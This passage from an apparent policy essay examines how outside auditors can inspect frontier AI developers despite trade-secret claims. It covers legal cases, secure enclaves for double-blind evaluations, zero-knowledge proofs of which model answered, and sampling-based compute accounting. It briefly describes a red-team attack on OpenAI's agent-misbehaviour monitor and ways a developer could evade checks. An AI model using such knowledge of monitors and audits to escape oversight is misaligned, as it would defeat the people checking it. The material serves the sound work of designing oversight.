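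METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it is not wholly independent of Anthropic by Anthropic's own standard. Companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations can cover the cost of using the models, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But only Anthropic can provide access to its unreleased models, and it could withdraw that access. METR's record suggests that this dependence has not silenced it so far, although outsiders would find it hard to notice if METR had softened a criticism.

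EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in the answer, but her point about repeatable tests is good. Other researchers can rerun METR's public tests and find its mistakes. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat most of the November analysis, and fifteen interviews would be hard to repeat even with full access.

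Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He also supported a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Anthropic could also show the same evidence to a second evaluator that had not worked with METR. If both independently reached the same conclusion, readers would have a better reason to believe it, even without seeing the evidence, and only a few more people would learn the secrets.

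Anthropic's general answer to such concerns is that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. That is true of the August report, where METR could compare the public and private versions. It is less true of the conclusion about bottlenecks, which the public cannot verify and has to accept on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

### What other developers have done

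OpenAI has also let outsiders test its internal controls. For a study published in October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities. Such tests are easier to interpret than forecasts because the company can try to reproduce each flaw and fix it. METR also carried out a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

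Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, though only for a pilot with a one-month window. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

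These agreements let government testers examine a model before and after its release. They can't replace an evaluator inside the company, who can observe the model during training and see how staff use it. Employees may have been using a model for months by the time the company submits it for pre-release testing.

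## How far can trade-secret claims block an audit?

Evaluators have worked inside frontier developers only on terms the companies accepted. Anthropic's terms let it remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, even if a court would not have considered it a trade secret. Protecting a secret in court is harder, because the company has to explain what the secret is and why it qualifies.

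### The legal tests

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court over the misuse of their secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

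The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a very similar test. The information must be secret from people who normally deal with that kind of information and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Neither test depends on whether publication would be dangerous, so a developer's plan for buying chips can qualify as easily as the design of a safeguard.

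Developers have unusually good reasons to rely on trade secrecy. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that it is often their only legal protection. A mathematical process produces model weights, so they lack the human author that US copyright requires, and patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. Publication also ends trade-secret protection, though not a patent or copyright.

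It is less clear whether an unfavourable safety finding qualifies as a trade secret. A company could argue that rivals would profit from learning which of its methods had failed, but it would have a weaker case if the finding were merely embarrassing. The EU directive's introductory notes support a broad claim, because they treat information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. However, they also call for a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and wanting to hide a safety problem from customers may not be one.

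### Showing a secret to an auditor

A company can take reasonable measures to protect a secret and still show it to people who need to see it. Training records remain a trade secret if an auditor accepts a duty of confidence before reading them, because rivals still do not know what the records contain. An auditor who then passes them on without permission commits misappropriation under the U.S. Code, and the company can sue. The EU directive also makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. It mentions audits required by law as a situation in which people may lawfully acquire trade secrets, while remaining bound by any duty of confidence.

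If an auditor puts a developer's secret online, a lawsuit can bring compensation, but rivals who have seen the secret will still know it. Developers therefore have good reason to care how an auditor reads and stores their records. This is a stronger argument for careful inspection than for refusing inspection.

Trade-secret law seldom forbids an audit, but it gives auditors no right of access. Unless another law requires the audit, the company can refuse it or agree only to a narrow one. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. These contracts can cover much more than trade secrets. An auditor who promises to keep all non-public information confidential cannot publish an embarrassing finding, even if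 it doesn't legally qualify as a trade secret.

### Monsanto and Philip Morris

A government can override a company's refusal by making disclosure compulsory. In the United States, companies have challenged such laws under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that required companies to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before selling a product. The agency could publish health and safety data and use one company's data when considering a rival's application. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. But it found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data knowing that the agency might use or disclose it, because the company had accepted that condition in exchange for permission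 to sell. For data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978 and marked as trade secrets, the statute had promised secrecy, so the government would have to pay if it broke that promise.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the whole property and is therefore automatically a taking. The other applied a more flexible test that weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

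Both cases mainly concerned what the government could do with the information after receiving it. If a law required a frontier developer to show its records to an auditor bound by confidentiality, the developer would keep its trade secrets, so the argument that publication destroys them would not apply. The developer might still argue that each additional reader makes theft more likely, but it would have to show that this added risk caused a serious economic loss. Neither case involved a compulsory AI audit, but they suggest that a confidential audit would be much easier to defend in court than forced publication.

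Promising secrecy makes companies more willing to hand over records, but under the Monsanto ruling it also creates an expectation of secrecy, which courts may protect if the government later wants to publish the records. Musser suggests that legislators avoid the promise and let companies take compensation claims to arbitration, as the pesticide law did. Some scholars object that the government may not make a company give up its property in exchange for a licence. An audit law could avoid much of this difficulty by promising secrecy for the records and stating from the start that the auditor's conclusions will be public.

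### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test of these arguments by an AI developer is xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as who owns the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it took the company's property, forced it to speak and was too vague.

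On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own secrets too abstract. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets mattered competitively, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

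A company in xAI's position could give away a secret by describing it precisely in a public complaint, but courts can usually solve this problem by accepting the description under seal. xAI's argument also looks weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own summaries. In Hattingh's example, a developer that has invented a better rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

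xAI came closer to winning on free speech. When the government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, as Lawfare explains. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. California would therefore have to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim, but had not shown that it was likely to.

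The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's claim that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its data sources. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

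An auditor might handle some information, such as details about training data, better than the public could. Musser warns that even general information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant harmful material where the developer will pick it up. Hattingh argues that information about sources also helps outsiders judge how exposed a model is to such an attack. An auditor could make that judgement without helping the attacker. Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators alone might serve part of the public interest, although it would not help customers who wanted to compare models themselves.

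Companies have also challenged laws that require them to report to the government. Oregon requires drug companies to report data on prices and revenue, and the state may publish trade secrets from these reports only if it considers publication to be in the public interest (PYMNTS). The Ninth Circuit upheld the law two to one, and the industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), has petitioned the Supreme Court. PhRMA asks how strictly courts should review such requirements, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no reasonable expectation that the Constitution will protect their trade secrets. In June the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If courts accept that heavy regulation lowers a company's expectation of trade-secret protection, AI developers will find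 takings claims harder to win as AI regulation grows.

### Secrecy claims in Europe

In the EU, a company that refuses to explain an automated decision about someone may have to show a court or regulator the trade secret it claims. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how it had reached this result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

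An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had supplied nothing new. CK went back to court, where an expert concluded that she needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

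In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the automated credit decision about her, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, explains that a threat to a trade secret can count in that balance but does not in principle defeat the right of access. Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, was incompatible with this case-by-case balancing.

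This procedure resembles audited secrecy because someone independent examines a secret that the person affected may never see in full. But CK's right concerned an automated decision about herself and would not entitle a safety auditor to inspect a frontier model. The authority also needs enough expertise to judge what it receives. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the judgment to add to the burden on supervisory authorities and raise questions about when and how companies should consult them.

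Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain in that work, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. A company therefore cannot refuse a valid request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. But it can argue that a particular record is not strictly necessary, and an investigator may have trouble rebutting that before seeing the record.

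### Secret software in criminal cases

American courts have reached different results when secret software affected a person's liberty. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who considered a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The program's maker treated how it weighted factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how it had produced his score. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

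The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings for judges, including one about the secrecy of the method, but these warnings do not help a defendant find a mistake in the formula.

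ProPublica had published an investigation of COMPAS two months before the ruling. Its journalists did not have the formula, but they compared defendants' scores with later arrests and found, as Musser recounts, that the program was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants. Outsiders can therefore sometimes find an important problem without seeing the trade secret. However, the journalists needed thousands of scores and outcomes, and could not use them to check whether the program had calculated Loomis's own score correctly.

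The defendant in *State v. Pickett* (2021) did better. New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use evidence from TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people, in a murder case. The defence asked to examine the source code, and the developer offered an inspection on terms the defence considered unworkable. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would have taken one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

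In *Pickett*, the appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. This let the defence's experts test the program while keeping the code secret from competitors. The court noted that independent reviewers had found flaws in similar programs once they could read the code. The Wisconsin court had treated the inputs and the score as enough, even though a confidential review could have protected the COMPAS formula too.

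### Contracts, lawsuits and safe harbours

Trade-secret law itself usually poses little risk to someone who studies a public AI product from outside. The U.S. Code does not treat reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by examining it, as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU directive also permits studying and testing products available to the public, except by people who are under a valid duty not to acquire the secret. A developer's terms of service can create such a duty, and a researcher who breaks them may face a claim for breach of contract or lose the account needed for the research.

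*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists copyright, contract and terms-of-service claims among the main legal risks to outside researchers. The Supreme Court had recently narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law, but NTIA found that this had not fully removed researchers' fears.

Even a weak lawsuit can be an effective threat because a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer it. In 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued a nonprofit that had collected posts to study hate speech. A trial judge dismissed the case the following year, and X appealed. In autumn 2026, more than three years after X sued, Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its attempt to revive the claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One judge doubted that the defendants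 could be liable for publishing true information.

A *safe harbour* is a promise, in law or in a company's own terms, that people who follow certain rules will not face particular penalties. In AI research, it could stop a developer from suing someone who tests its safeguards in good faith and reports flaws responsibly. It could also stop the developer from closing the researcher's account, which it can otherwise do without a lawsuit.

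The rules have to distinguish research from misuse. A developer may mistake a tester for someone distilling the model, and a thief could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose targeted safe harbours that apply only if auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap in which nobody is responsible for harm an auditor causes. NTIA similarly recommends vetting researchers before giving them access to sensitive parts of a system, then limiting and monitoring that access.

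Safe harbours would most help independent researchers who can already query a model. An auditor who needs the weights or internal records would still require the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### Reporting wrongdoing

An auditor bound by confidentiality may discover something illegal. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions gives individuals immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

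The protection applies to any individual, so it can cover an auditor's staff as well as the developer's employees. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover certain extra damages or its lawyers' fees if it later sues that person for taking a trade secret.

But the immunity is narrow. It does not cover giving the secret to a journalist or posting it online, and it does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain evidence. It does not protect an auditor who thinks a model is dangerous but does not suspect that anybody has broken a law. Nor does it protect an auditor who finds a public risk report misleading, unless misleading the public in that way might be illegal. The provision mentions only trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract.

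EU law offers broader protection. Under the directive, courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. That wording could cover serious misconduct that broke no specific law, and it does not limit disclosure to officials and lawyers. An auditor would still have to convince a court that the company's conduct was bad enough, which is a considerable risk when the safety judgement is disputed.

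### One auditor for several rivals

Developers also reasonably worry that auditors cannot forget what they learn at one company when they audit a rival. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so the same one may serve several competitors. METR, for example, used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report, and later saw Anthropic's training data and forecasts for a future model.

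An auditor could reveal a secret without handing over a document or even noticing. Suppose she has seen one company save a lot of computing power with an unusual training method. If she asks engineers at another company why they haven't tried it, they may guess where the idea came from.

If an auditor accidentally hinted at a company's secrets to a rival, the company would have trouble proving it in court. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026. The judge found that xAI had not made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was receiving or using secrets brought over by xAI's former staff. xAI may simply have had no case. But if a company struggles to trace information through employees who moved to a rival, it would probably find an auditor's accidental hint even harder to trace.

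Developers already accept a larger risk than an audit when their engineers change jobs. An engineer may know a training method in detail and then work full time for a competitor, while an auditor has no model of her own to improve. She also has a strong reason to be careful, because one proven leak could lead every company to deny her organisation access.

Several precautions would reduce the risk further. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. An auditing organisation could assign a separate team to each developer. In a comment cited by NTIA, ARC, the organisation from which METR emerged, offered as a model the New York Federal Reserve's placement of a team inside every major bank in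 the city.

Using a completely separate team for each company would lose one of the main benefits of a shared auditor. An auditor who has seen four companies monitor their AI agents can tell which one is doing it badly and warn all four about a flaw that one of them missed. The auditor could keep that benefit by sharing lessons about safeguards between teams while restricting what it learns about training. This would be hardest in an audit of how fast AI is improving, which depends on training details.

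## Can secrets be inspected without being leaked?

A confidentiality agreement lets a company punish a leak only after it has happened. So when companies and courts let outsiders read secret software, they have added practical controls such as guarded rooms and computers with no internet connection. In three well-documented cases, no leak of the software has become public. The inspectors had more trouble establishing what they were looking at and whether it was good enough.

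### Three inspections of secret software

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, so that Britain could check the equipment its phone companies were buying. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff held British security clearance and could read Huawei's source code. An oversight board with members from the government, the phone companies and Huawei published a report every year. The board also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check that the centre was independent of Huawei.

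The inspectors found many faults. The board's 2019 report described a product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. With so many copies, a company can easily fix a flaw in one and miss it in the others. British officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

The centre also had great difficulty matching the source code it inspected to the software that phone networks run, because Huawei's process for compiling the source code into that software was so inconsistent. The inspectors could therefore have approved source code that differed from what the phone masts were running. In 2018 and 2019, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had the risks under control.

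Two groups examined the same kind of Toyota software and reached different conclusions. In 2010, American regulators asked NASA whether electronics could explain reports of Toyota cars accelerating on their own. NASA's engineers had access to more than 280,000 lines of code. After ten months, they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents, but they warned that this did not prove that no such fault existed. The public version of their report had passages blacked out to protect Toyota's confidential information.

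Lawyers for crash victims later obtained longer access to Toyota's code. Under a court's confidentiality order, a team led by the software engineer Michael Barr read it in a guarded room with no internet connection. Barr told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not detect the failure. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory could detect and correct such errors. The jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash, although Barr had not shown that this particular fault caused it. The code is still secret, even though Barr's testimony about it is public.

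AI auditors could make the same mistake NASA reportedly made. They could read every line of a program and still reach the wrong conclusion because they accepted a false statement about the machine that runs it.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath tester made by the German company Dräger. The defendants hired a firm called Base One to examine the source code under confidentiality terms, and Dräger hired another, SysTest. Base One harshly criticized the code, reporting that an automated tool had flagged about three possible errors for every five lines. It also criticized the program's unusual way of averaging readings, which combined each new reading with the average so far and so gave the last reading as much weight as all the earlier ones together. SysTest, however, considered the program reliable.

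The review also found a definite error that could make the machine report the wrong result when police took a third breath sample. The state's Supreme Court ordered a correction and accepted the Alcotest's results in general, subject to conditions. The court explained the error publicly in its ruling without revealing Dräger's code.

Experts hired by opposing sides can disagree indefinitely about whether a program is good enough, but anyone with access can reproduce a specific error. An auditor allowed to publish only a little should probably prioritize specific, reproducible errors.

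### Rooms, devices and teams

The controls in these cases were mostly old-fashioned. In a reading room, the auditor sees the material on the owner's premises and leaves without a copy. A *clean team*, which lawyers use in company mergers, is a small group that reads a rival's sensitive records and passes on only its conclusions. Without one, competitors discussing a merger might learn each other's prices, call off the deal, and use that knowledge to compete.

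Software companies have used a similar division of labour, called a *clean room*, to copy what a product does without copying its code. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies had one group study the basic software in IBM's personal computer and describe what it did. A second group, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description. In an AI audit, some auditors could likewise read the training records and write down their findings, and colleagues who had never seen the records could judge those findings and talk to the public.

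Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out what such controls have to prevent. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. It lists seven risks:

- someone steals the model
- someone reconstructs its abilities from what they learn
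- someone tampers with the model
- someone uses the access to get past its safeguards
- an evaluator exposes a secret by accident
- an intruder gets hold of an evaluator's login
- access continues after it should have ended.

The last two are easy to overlook because they don't require the auditor to be dishonest. The reported break-in to Mythos Preview through a contractor suggests that a forgotten account can do more damage than a dishonest auditor.

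Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each of these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. With separate ratings, a company can't refuse all access by citing the danger of losing its weights. An auditor investigating an incident, for example, may need the logs and two interviews but not the weights. The company can grant only the access the audit needs, limit how long it lasts and assume that somebody will eventually break in.

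Company laptops, such as the ones Anthropic gave METR, let the company block copying and record which files an auditor opens, but they also let the company infer what the auditor suspects. A manager who notices that the auditor has opened the same deleted test four times has time to prepare an explanation. Auditors therefore need somewhere to write and talk that the company cannot monitor, even if the secrets stay inside the company.

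Splitting an audit among several people limits how much any one of them can leak. One auditor might see the training data, another the computing records and a third the safeguards. This works well for questions within one area, but badly when the danger comes from a combination of them, for example when the training data contains a hazard that the safeguards don't cover. At least one person has to see enough of each part to notice such a danger, and that person should probably work on site under the tightest rules.

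### Running a test in a secure enclave

Even the most secure room does not help when the auditor wants to keep its test questions from the company and the company wants to keep its weights from the auditor. If the auditor sends the questions over an ordinary connection, the company can read them, and the auditor has to trust it not to keep copies.

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from whoever runs the machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data. The encryption key is temporary, and the chip destroys it when the enclave shuts down.

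Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an auditor and a company can run a test inside one:

1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of all its software. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
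3. If the fingerprint is the one they expect, the company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. Each also sends the code it wants to run.
4. Each party reads and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Approving the code is difficult because it may itself be a trade secret. The proposed solution lets the company black out parts of the code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but knows that it can't send the questions to the company.

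OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and doing the computation took only 71 seconds of that.

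The 2024 trial left two technical problems open. It did not hide the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a frontier developer would want to protect. Large models also run on many chips at once, and an observer might learn something about a model by timing the traffic between the chips. The researchers said this needed more work before anyone relied on large groups of enclaves.

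In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets on both sides. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the model was one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models, and the auditors could not see its weights. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not have real secrets on both sides.

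Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so the trial is evidence about the method, not about the model's safety. They acknowledge that the auditors could not inspect all of Gemini's private code or confirm that it used only approved functions, because rewriting all of it to use open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. They also acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and get exactly the same result. This is a milder version of the problem at Banbury, where inspectors could not easily match the code they read to the software in use.

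A more serious weakness is that Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's statement about its software. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In this trial, Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. Nothing suggests that it cheated, but an auditor who distrusted Google would have had less protection than the word "cryptographic" implies. The trial would have been more convincing if the enclave had run on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier.

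An enclave's encryption slows the chip by less than 5%, but approving the tester's code can cause much longer delays. A tester trying to break a safeguard reads each answer before deciding what to try next, so if each new piece of code took 28 minutes to approve, 100 rounds would require about 47 hours of approvals. The parties can reduce this by approving a program that lets the tester enter prompts freely, but then they have to decide in advance how much of the model's output the tester may keep.

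The same software has helped outsiders study social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which researchers used private data from the video platform Dailymotion, and similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn. The US standards agency NIST is now working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that keep both the developer's and the data owner's material private.

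### Proving which model answered

An enclave can show that a particular model was tested, but not that the company serves customers the same model afterwards. The company could quietly switch to a cheaper model or a compressed version of the tested one, and customers would struggle to notice because the answers would still read well.

A *zero-knowledge proof* proves that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that applies such proofs to inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then supply a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it.

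Proofs of this kind turn the computation into an enormous set of equations, each linking one step to the next. The prover encodes them so that a single false step causes errors throughout much of the encoded data. The checker needs to test only a few random points, because a false proof would almost certainly fail at one of them. To keep the weights secret, the prover mixes in random numbers that hide the real values but leave the equations intact.

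Without that masking, the proofs themselves would leak information. *Sable* (2026), a proof system without zero knowledge, would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. A popular model can answer that many questions in minutes, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures. A token is a word or part of a word, and an H100 is a type of AI chip.

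| Task | Time, size or cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove answers on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Store the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Extra computing, compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |

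Proving every answer would take so much computation that no company is likely to do it. An auditor could instead request proofs for a random sample of answers after the company has given them, so the company could not behave well only when it was being checked. If the company had swapped models for 1% of requests, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing the swap. For 1,024-token requests, one H100 could produce those 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

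Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest company sometimes can't supply the proof that plan requires. FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies run their models with rounded decimals because that is faster. The two versions can produce different words when an answer is long or two words are almost equally likely, so an honest company could fail a random check. Repeated failures would also leak a little information about the model, because whether a proof succeeds depends on calculations the company wants to hide.

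Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking a random sample of the calculations a model actually performs. If half of them are wrong, each sample has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the problem, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat who could retry 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of succeeding, or less than one in two trillion. The method checks three separate groups this way, so it takes 315 samples.

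At this setting, a provider could skip almost half of the work on every answer and never fail a check. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song argues that the usual ways of cheating, such as substituting a smaller model, spoil far more than half of the calculations. That is plausible for a company trying to save money, but an auditor worried about deliberate sabotage would want the stricter setting.

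Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage over enclaves for people who distrust hardware companies. An enclave is only as trustworthy as its manufacturer's keys and firmware, and Song points out that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A proof depends on mathematics and correct software. Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to verify FlashProve's main security properties, but it does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy the system yet.

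These proofs show which computation ran, not that it was safe. If a model gave someone accurate instructions for making a pathogen, FlashProve could prove that the model produced them. The proof would show whether a filter had screened the answer only if the company had also committed to the filter. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover outside classifiers, although a company could add separate commitments for them.

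The proofs would still be useful to an auditor, who could print the model's fingerprint in the audit report. A hospital that later bought the model could then check that it was the one the auditor had tested. The proofs would not show that the auditor's judgement was correct, but they would prevent the company from quietly applying it to a different model.

### Accounting for compute without revealing research

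Compute accounting, in which an auditor checks that a company's declared work accounts for its chip use, raises a similar problem. The job logs reveal what the company is researching and how much it spends on each project, information that rivals would value. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would depend on this kind of checking.

A company could commit to its logs the same way it could commit to its weights. At the end of each week, it would calculate a fingerprint of each job record, combine these fingerprints into one and give that to the auditor, while keeping the records themselves. Months later, the auditor could choose some jobs at random and ask to see only those records. If the company had rewritten one, the record's fingerprint would no longer match.

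Suppose the company had mislabelled 5% of its jobs, for example by recording capabilities research as safety research. If the auditor opened 60 records at random, the chance of finding at least one false label would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95%. This assumes the auditor can recognise a false label on sight. The auditor would see only 60 jobs, perhaps out of tens of thousands.

A random sample is less useful for finding one large secret training run, which might occupy a single record. To find such a run, the company could put all its logs into an enclave with a program that adds up the declared chip hours, subtracts them from the hours the chips were running and releases only the difference. If 6% of the hours were undeclared, the auditor would learn that figure but not what the company did with the other 94%.

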